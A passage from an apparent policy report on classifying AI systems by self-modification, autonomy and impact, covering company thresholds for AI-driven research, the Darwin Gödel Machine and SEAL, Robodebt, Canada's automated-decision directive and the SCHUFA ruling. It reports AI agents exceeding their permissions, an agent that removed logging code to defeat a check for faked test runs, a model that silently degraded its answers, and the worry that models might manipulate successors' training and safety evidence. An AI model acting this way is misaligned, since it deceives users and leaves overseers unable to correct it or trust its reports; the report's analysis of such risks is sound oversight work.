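In the OpenAI cases, a label would have described the permissions that the agents exceeded. It might have correctly recorded that an agent was allowed to look up public data, but this would have been little use to the owner of the systems the agent changed. Some of the agents ran on internal models that OpenAI was still training or testing, so a rule that applied only when a product went on sale would not have covered them.

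A company could state in advance whether a model under test can reach the live internet, which passwords and accounts it can access, and who reads the logs. These facts would have been more useful, and an inspector could check all of them. After deployment, the most useful figures would probably be the number of irreversible actions an agent took without approval and the total number of actions it took. Anthropic has shown that a company can estimate something close to this from its own records, but it did so voluntarily, and the Index suggests that many others won't unless a law requires it.

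## Self-improving AI: thresholds in company frameworks and bills

Some of the OpenAI models that exceeded their permissions in 2026 were still in training or testing. AI companies also use internal models to help build their next models, which is the loosest form of self-modification. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all set thresholds for this kind of work. Two research systems from 2025 modified themselves more literally: one edited its own code, and the other retrained its own weights.

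### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine produces generations of coding agents, each of which makes the next by editing a copy of its own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses tests instead:

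1. An archive starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and the code around it, such as its prompts and tools.
2. A search program picks a parent from the archive.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code, for instance to add a better tool for changing files.
4. The search program scores the new agent on programming tasks and checks that it runs and can still edit code.
5. If it passes that check, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The cycle then repeats.

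The program keeps weak agents because some of them have strong descendants. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, while the first agent solved 20 percent. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

These gains are now dated. By June 2026, leading models had come close to a perfect score on SWE-bench, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The experiment is still instructive because the language model's weights never changed, so all of the improvement came from the code around the model. The agents also couldn't edit the search program, so people still controlled how it picked parents and which agents it kept.

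### A model that writes its own training data

SEAL, short for Self-Adapting LLMs, does change its weights. Suppose the researchers want it to learn the contents of an article about a bridge:

1. The model reads the article and writes a "self-edit", which is new training text, such as a list of facts that follow from the article. It can also choose settings for the training, such as how large each adjustment should be.
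2. A fixed procedure trains a copy of the model on that text.
3. The copy answers questions about the bridge without seeing the article.
4. The researchers' training method rewards self-edits that led to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained on the article alone answered 33.5 percent of such questions correctly, and one trained on SEAL's text answered 47.0 percent. SEAL's text also worked better than text from GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model. But as the researchers applied more self-edits in a row, the model got worse at answering questions about earlier articles. A test run before those edits would have overstated its later accuracy on those articles.

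### What followed in 2026

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (July 2026), a survey, describes two later systems that choose their changes more cleverly or make them sooner. The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by how productive all their descendants are. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task, so nobody can test those tools before release.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) says a self-edit can in principle be any code that a system runs to improve its future performance, whether by changing the weights, the way the model produces answers, or the software around it. In practice, both that study and SEAL let the model choose only training data and settings, and people decided everything else. The definition would cover three of the four forms of self-modification, and perhaps the fourth, but the experiments covered only a narrow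 part of one.

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the Japanese company Sakana AI has opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same.

### Thresholds at three companies

The large developers' thresholds are about AI that does AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement, which OpenAI wrote in 2025. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold, which a model can cross in two ways, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels.

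| Threshold | What AI must do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No release until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks |
| OpenAI: Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development as well |
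| Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Closer monitoring, a published risk report and outside review |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind: automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with still stronger security |

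The companies measure capability and its effect on research, so none of these thresholds depends on whether a system can edit itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code for 80 rounds and would have crossed none of them, because it did not change the pace of AI research at a large company. A model with fixed weights, no memory and no access to its own code could cross several if enough researchers used it well.

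Anthropic's policy once had a threshold closer to autonomy. The first version, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt by themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it had decided that these abilities didn't need the stronger safeguards at the levels it had first considered. It added a threshold for AI research at the same time.

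Google's phrase "any team of researchers" could mean one team or every team. Anthropic and Google treat cost differently. If a team costs $10 million a year, an AI replacement that costs $40 million would count as competitive under Anthropic's rule but probably not under Google's.

The response when a model crosses a threshold also depends heavily on the company's judgment. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines those safeguards. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for release and for high-risk internal use, but not for further development. It recommends a security level for each threshold but can accept a lower one if, for example, other developers protect similar models no better. *Google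 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the latest version an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgment.

Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the industry list is much stricter. That list asks developers for a strong argument that not even a state's spies or the company's own chief executive could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to the list on its own, because less careful competitors would carry on. It promises to delay a model that has passed the threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

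### What the companies say about their models

Anthropic has published the most about how close its models are to these thresholds. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

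In July Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers and hadn't accelerated progress enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying the pace of progress hadn't doubled, but "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. In September Anthropic still rated the risk as low for its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

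The decision on Mythos 5.2 in November was more controversial. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's judgments on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment, but not its decision that the model fell short of the research threshold. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz also objected to the process, saying that the company collects a lot of data and then decides by intuition.

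OpenAI has been less specific. In August 2025 it judged that GPT-5 was below its High level for self-improvement. In June 2026 it wrote that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, as *RSI Is the New AGI* reports. The phrase is awkward because OpenAI's framework uses recursive self-improvement to define its Critical level, though there the term means fully automated research. It is hard to tell whether current systems have reached even the High level. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday measures only run time, so it doesn't show that each researcher has the equivalent of at least one assistant.

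Outsiders have had little chance to check companies' judgments about self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the developer loses money if it has.

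Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of the company's levels for AI research. The company may use its own research progress as evidence for such judgments, reasoning that nobody outside is likely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research with its models. This is sensible, but it means that only Google has the best evidence.

### The arithmetic of a speed-up

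Even if a company automates most of a research project, the remaining work limits how much faster the project can go. Suppose a project takes 100 days without AI. If AI does half of the work ten times faster, that half takes 5 days and the other half still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days and runs about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does 90 percent of the work ten times faster, that part takes 9 days and the rest takes 10, so the project runs about 5.3 times as fast.

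In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the total speed rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program.

| AI's speed on its share | AI does 50% | AI does 80% | AI does 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times faster | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 times faster | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
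| 100 times faster | 2.0 | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| No time at all | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The work that AI doesn't do soon limits the overall speed-up. If AI does its share ten times faster (*k* = 10), it would have to do 56 percent of the work to double the overall speed, and 89 percent to reach the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up would fit an AI that does 53 percent of the work ten times faster or 63 percent of it four times faster, so we can't tell from the overall speed-up alone how much of the research AI has taken over.

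Anthropic has published several figures that resemble *s* or *k* but don't exactly measure either. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from at most a few percent before February 2025. That figure covers only the writing of code, and engineers also spend time deciding what to build, reviewing code and waiting for results. Reviewing takes longer when there is more code to read, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up.

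Anthropic's engineers were also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's later estimate of 1.9 is lower still. The three figures measure different things, and they are smaller for measures closer to research progress.

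A test that Anthropic runs on every new model gives a cleaner value for *k*, but only on one kind of task. The model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These figures measure the program's speed, not how quickly Claude works. If such tasks made up a tenth of a research project, doing them 52 times faster than a person would make the whole project only about 11 percent faster.

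Much of what remains is judging which experiments are worth running. In one study, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two people closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

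Computing time also limits the speedup. If 40 of the project's 100 days are spent on training runs that can't be shortened, the project would run only 2.5 times as fast even if AI did everything else instantly.

### What someone would have to measure

To estimate *s*, a company would need records of how its staff spent their time before they had AI, including time spent waiting. To estimate *k*, it would need to compare the same kinds of task with and without AI, ideally with tasks assigned at random, and count the time spent checking and repairing the results. Asking staff how much AI speeds them up isn't enough. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't make people better at judging their own speed.

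Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. Even a perfect estimate of research speed therefore wouldn't show whether a model had crossed it, because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress, especially if researchers find the easiest ideas first.

AI progress also compounds from year to year. In an example from Anthropic, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold.

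The policy compares this pace with what Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or chips, caused much of the increase, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

In July 2026 Anthropic changed the threshold again to deal with a case that readers had raised. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year, a chip shortage would now cut that to 5, and AI triples the reduced pace to 15. Progress is then three times as fast as it would have been without AI but only 1.5 times as fast as before, and under the current rule the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the shortage and the AI speedup may continue to offset each other, so there is less reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

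That may be right about the trend, but the company would by then depend on AI for two-thirds of its progress. If the chip shortage ended, the pace could suddenly triple from its old level with no improvement in the AI. The rule is also why METR's estimate could reach 3 without Anthropic's threshold being met. Which of them is closer to the truth depends on how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, which nobody can observe at a company where all the staff use AI. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

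### Self-improvement in codes and bills

Public texts mention self-improvement more often than they attach duties to it. The G7's voluntary October 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks companies should consider. A recital in the EU's AI Act is very similar. Neither gives a threshold, even though companies often use a large model's answers to train a smaller, cheaper one.

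The US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing advanced systems without taking part. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that meets, or could easily be modified to meet, all three of these conditions: it works autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and it may be able to change its own functions in ways that could escape human control.

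The bill mentions autonomy, capability and self-modification, but which developers have to take part in the testing depends on whether training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A regulator can check this figure more easily than whether a system might one day escape control by rewriting itself, and can apply the threshold before anyone knows what the model can do.

Anthropic made a similar choice when it proposed a law of its own in June 2026. The proposal covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The threshold for automated research stays in Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic (2026) suggests that a capability threshold may make sense in the law later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

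The company thresholds may still gain legal force indirectly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. The public can then hold a company to its framework, but the company writes the framework and can change it. Anthropic revised its research threshold twice between February and July 2026. Both revisions seem to be honest attempts to fix unclear wording, though the second made the threshold harder to cross just as Anthropic's models were getting closer to it.

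### Is self-modification a useful place to draw the line?

Under the broad definition of a self-edit, a law requiring special approval for any AI that modifies itself could cover a meal-planning assistant that notes a user's nut allergy, even though the note makes the assistant safer. If the law also counted helping to build a successor as self-modification, it would cover every AI company that uses its own models to write training code, which is now the whole industry. Regulators couldn't use such a broad category to decide where to look first.

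A law that counted only changes to weights as self-modification would cover SEAL, which learned facts from short articles, but not the Darwin Gödel Machine or Live-SWE-Agent.

Anthropic ran into a related problem in June 2026 when it tried to limit the use of its Fable 5 model for developing frontier AI. The model would give worse help with such work without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Willison (2026) objects that a model might silently corrupt its answers about the design of AI chips, and reports that Anthropic backed down after an outcry from researchers. Such limits are hard to apply partly because a question about chip design looks much the same whether it comes from a student, a chip maker or a rival lab.

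People who want to regulate self-modification can reasonably reply that a system that changes itself can make every earlier safety test out of date. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a small example. To fix agents that falsely claimed to have run tests, the researchers built a check that looked for markers in the agents' logs. One agent disobeyed its instructions and got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers. The problem remained, but the check could no longer detect it.

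Updates by human engineers can also make a test out of date. A fault in a hospital's new scan reader matters just as much whether a person or a program introduced it. This suggests that the rule should apply to any untested change, whoever made it. The FDA's change plans for medical devices work roughly this way. Such a rule would suit the Darwin Gödel Machine quite well, since each new agent is a separate version that someone can test and discard. It would not suit Live-SWE-Agent, because that system may write a tool, use it and finish the job within minutes.

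Self-modification poses an additional problem when AI helps to build its successor. Anthropic warns that systems used widely inside AI companies could manipulate the training of the next models and the evidence about their safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* describes a related worry that the occasional misalignment in today's models could become more common and harder to understand as they build the next generation. Engineers can also make mistakes or lie, but no single engineer writes most of the code, runs the experiments and grades the results.

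Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, with another Claude model judging success. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a researcher whose work had gone off course. Claude did so 64 percent of the time, again with Claude as the judge. There is no sign that either result is dishonest, but if a future model favoured its successors, figures produced this way would be a poor way to detect it.

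This is a reason to regulate AI research done by AI, but not to put the meal planner in the same class. One of Anthropic's smaller rules separates the two better than its main threshold. It requires the company's risk reports to cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whether or not progress has doubled. An inspector with access to the company's logs could check whether this research is happening, who can stop it, and whether anyone other than the model has tested the result.

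## Automated government and credit decisions: simple software with great effect

Australia's Robodebt scheme billed hundreds of thousands of people for welfare debts they didn't owe. It used arithmetic simple enough to do by hand and never changed its own rules, so it would not have crossed any of the thresholds for self-improving AI. Canada's federal government classifies automated systems by how their decisions affect people, so strict duties can apply there even to a formula this simple. The EU's highest court has considered whether a credit score is itself a decision if banks nearly always follow it.

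### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how it went wrong and made 57 recommendations.

In outline, the scheme worked like this:

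1. The department compared the income a person had reported while on benefits with the tax office's figure for the year.
2. If the two didn't match, it asked the person to explain the difference.
3. If the person couldn't show what they had earned and when, it divided the yearly income evenly between the fortnights.
4. It recalculated the benefits from this average and billed the person for the difference.

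The third step was the mistake, because a yearly average doesn't show what a person earned in each fortnight. In Australia, the rate of benefit depends on those fortnightly earnings, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13. They claim benefits only while out of work and truthfully report no income. Averaging spreads their annual income of A$13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 in each, so all 13 truthful reports look false.

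A hypothetical benefit that pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, illustrates the size of the bill.

| | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$600 | A$400 |
| Benefit paid each fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| "Overpayment" over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$2,600 |

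Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns A$500 every fortnight, so testing it on people with steady pay would not have revealed the error. But pay often varies for people who move in and out of work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, writes in The Conversation that recipients of Newstart and Youth Allowance payments made up 75 percent of those affected. Between 20 and 40 percent of these recipients had earnings while on the payments.

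A recipient could correct the error by proving what they had earned in each fortnight, sometimes up to five years earlier. The commission called this burden unreasonable, in passages of its report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, because recipients had been given no reason to expect such a demand when they claimed.

### What the scheme cost, and who could have stopped it

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims. The figures probably differ because some people received a debt notice but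 never paid.

The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and in 2020 the government agreed to settle with the victims for A$1.2 billion. A refund could reverse only part of the harm. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Officials had plenty of warning. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected the use of averaging in individual cases, and the Ombudsman questioned its legality again in 2018. In the preface to the report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". Investigating whether any individual should answer for the scheme took much longer. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*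 (2026) reported on six people whom the royal commission had referred.

Self-modification would have been useless as a warning sign for Robodebt, because the system did not learn. The EU's AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt either, since the software only executed a rule that people had written.

Autonomy would have been a better sign, because the scheme involved less human checking than before. But more checking would have helped only if staff had asked whether the average was evidence of a debt at all, as people outside the department did for years. An official who only confirmed that A$13,000 divided by 26 is A$500 would have approved the false debt.

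### Canada's four impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to most federal departments, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. It covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", from a set of fixed rules to a neural network. It applies even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

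The directive has four impact levels, which depend largely on how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The duties below come from its 2023 text.

| Level | Typical effects | Score | Final decision | Expert review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | 0–25% | The system may decide alone | None | None |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | The system may decide alone | At least one expert | None |
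| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | A person | At least one expert | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | A person | At least two experts | The Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its earlier proposal, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV and required an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II.

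Canada uses autonomy differently from most of the agent scales. The department first assesses a system's impact, and that impact limits how much the system may do alone. ExxonMobil uses the same order for its agents, but Canada's version is a public rule with published results.

### Scoring an invented benefits system

A department finds its system's level by answering 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps it has taken to reduce the risk. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum score for each area. Suppose a department wants to use a formula like Robodebt's to find and bill people it has overpaid. The right-hand column gives invented scores for this example.

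| Risk area | Maximum | This system |
|---|---|---|
| Project (such as the reasons for automating and the people it serves) | 22 | 13 |
| System (such as its capabilities and who built it) | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm (such as whether it learns and can explain its results) | 15 | 3 |
| Decision (what kind of decision it is) | 8 | 8 |
| Impact (such as effects on income and health, and reversibility) | 52 | 36 |
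| Data (such as its sensitivity and source) | 55 | 23 |
| Total | 169 | 92 |

The system scores 92 out of 169, or 54 percent, which makes it Level III. A person has to make each final decision.

The mitigation questions, which cover matters such as consultation, data quality, audit trails, appeals and privacy, can change this result. If a department gets at least 62 of the 77 available points (80 percent), the tool takes 15 percent off the risk score. The benefits system would fall from 92 to 78.2 points, or 46 percent of the maximum. That would put it at Level II, where the 2023 text lets a system bill people without a human decision.

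Some reduction makes sense, because a wrong bill does less damage if the recipient can appeal easily. But the full reduction starts at 62 mitigation points and a department with 61 gets none, which gives that department a reason to look for the easiest extra point. That point might come from better privacy protection, which does nothing for someone who gets a wrong bill. The reduction can move any system with a risk score between 51 and about 59 percent from Level III to Level II.

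The system's technique affects the score much less. If the department replaced its formula with a learning model that nobody could explain, and the model got all 15 points for the algorithm, the total would rise to 104, or 62 percent, which is still Level III. But technique can decide the level when a score is near a boundary. With the full reduction, the learning model would score 52 percent and stay at Level III, while the simple formula would drop to Level II. The same false bills could therefore need a human decision if a neural network produced them, but not if simple division did.

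The directive treats changes to a system similarly to the FDA's change plans. Using an older system for a new group of people brings it under the directive, but retraining its model does so only if the retraining significantly affects what the system can do.

### Who checks the answers

The department that wants to use the system answers the questions itself and has to publish the results. Peer reviewers provide an outside check only from Level II upwards, so no expert has to look at a system that a department wrongly scores at Level I.

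The tool also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one, so a department can get lighter duties by knowing less about the people it affects. If the benefits department had never studied how long the effects of a false debt last, its score might fall by eight points, from 92 to 84. That is just under 50 percent, so the system would be at Level II before any mitigation.

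The directive might not even have covered Robodebt. The scope guide excludes systems that "automate calculations" or apply straightforward criteria set out in law. Averaging is a calculation, so a department convinced that averaging was lawful could have claimed the exclusion. Robodebt would probably still have been covered, because the average replaced a judgment about whether the person owed anything, and the guide includes systems that match data for an officer. But the department that expected the money would have been the first to decide whether the directive applied. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is outside the directive.

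Most of the public evidence on compliance comes from the government, and it covers the rules more than how well departments follow them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which staff wrote for consultation, lists scope, periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. The government later published an early register of its AI systems. Officials compiled it partly from access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament, so the published assessments evidently didn't show everywhere departments use AI. Some systems in the register may not need an assessment, so this gap doesn't prove that departments breached the directive.

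Independent auditors could settle much more by sampling 30 published assessments, answering the same questions from the systems' documents and from interviews with the people affected, and counting how many systems change level.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

Canada's directive applies whether or not an officer signs the decision, but EU data protection law seems at first to depend on whether a person does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This combines a test of autonomy with a test of impact. A company might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision.

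The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the details secret. It said its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

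The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejected that defence. Its reasoning had four main steps:

1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. SCHUFA produces the score by automated profiling.
3. The score affects people significantly, because a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.
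4. If a lender "draws strongly" on the score, calculating it is therefore already an automated decision, and SCHUFA is the one making it.

The court also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone counted as making the decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

This was the court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Scoring of this kind is now prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden for it to decide whether German law provides such an authorisation.

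It is unclear how much influence a score must have on a lender's decision for the ruling to apply. The Wiesbaden court had found that low scores nearly always led to refusal, so the judges in Luxembourg didn't have to settle the question. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores is probably drawing strongly on the score, but it is much harder to say whether a bank that refuses 70 is doing so.

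Uber's case was simpler because no person signed off on the decisions. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for telling them too little about it. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

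Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". After SCHUFA, having a person quickly sign off on each suspension might not have been enough.

### Reviewers who agree with the machine

A label such as "human in the loop" describes a procedure, but SCHUFA suggests that a regulator should also check how often the person departs from the machine's recommendation. If the person almost never does, the machine may be making the decision in practice.

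The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much harm is possible even when software formally only advises. A risk-scoring system helped officials choose which families to investigate but didn't make the final decisions. Thousands of families still ended up in debt, and authorities took more than a thousand children from their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

There are few good figures on how often reviewers defer to machines, and the rate surely varies from job to job. The Wiesbaden court's finding that banks follow low credit scores in "almost all cases" is one of the clearest, but it can't serve as a general rate.

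A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 applicants with low scores and refuses 980 of them. The officer may have accepted the scores without checking them, or may have read every file and found that the score was usually right. The bank could find out by adding 50 test files with an obvious mistake, such as another person's unpaid debt. If the officer catches 45, the review is working well, but if the officer catches only five, the review misses 90% of obvious errors despite having a human in the loop.

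European regulators have begun to define what a real human review requires. Under the Dutch data protection authority's guidance, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, not just the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Britain has loosened its own version of Article 22, but under its draft guidance, rubber-stamping a recommendation still doesn't count as review, the law firm Stevens & Bolton reports.

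The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) advises that high-risk decisions need more formal and robust oversight than low-risk ones, and that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on how an organisation designs it.

Canada's proposed 2024 wording would require departments to record each time a person overrides a system and to use the records to find problems. It is much easier for an inspector to check these records than to work out what an officer was thinking, but the inspector would also need test files to tell whether a lack of overrides was a bad sign.

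### Disputes over impact and systems with no fixed use

People can also disagree about what counts as a large impact. Canada's questionnaire assigns up to 55 points for data and 52 for impact. A system that handles very sensitive records but makes trivial decisions can therefore score as high as one that uses a few ordinary records to cut off someone's income. Privacy experts may think this is right, but people who have lost their benefits probably disagree.

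Robodebt is hard to classify even with hindsight. A debt of A$2,600 is reversible in principle, and the government did eventually pay people back, which might suggest Level II. But the fear, the debt collectors and the deaths suggest Level III or IV. Scale also matters, because a moderate harm to one person becomes more serious when the same formula does it to 400,000. Credit scores raise a similar problem, because a single refusal may be a nuisance, but the same low score can lead one lender after another to refuse the same person.

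The questionnaire works worst for general-purpose systems. It asks what decision the system will support, who will be affected and what data it will use, and a department that buys an AI assistant for office work may not know. Suppose the assistant is bought for drafting emails, which needs no assessment, and an officer later pastes in a benefits application and asks whether to refuse it. This use needs an assessment, because the scope guide covers chatbots that officers use to recommend a course of action, but perhaps only the officer knows about it.

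The advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada wants stronger safeguards for such systems. Its *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring, scenario planning, and safety cases like those in nuclear power and aviation. These would be excessive for an email assistant, but a department could simply block the assistant from opening benefits files until someone has assessed that use.

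The government could also give "unknown" the highest score for each question. At present, the less a department knows about how its staff will use a system, the lower the system scores. The change would give departments a good reason to find out.

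## Should control over outcomes decide the class? The argument and its objections

Canada's directive classifies automated systems by how their decisions affect people, and the EU's AI Act classifies them mostly by use. Both are close to the view that control over outcomes, rather than autonomy, should determine a system's class. Control over outcomes means how far a system determines what happens to people or things, and who can foresee, stop or undo it. On this view, whether the system runs alone, learns or rewrites its own code doesn't matter in itself.

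### The argument in steps

1. The point of classifying systems is to put heavier duties on those that can do more harm.
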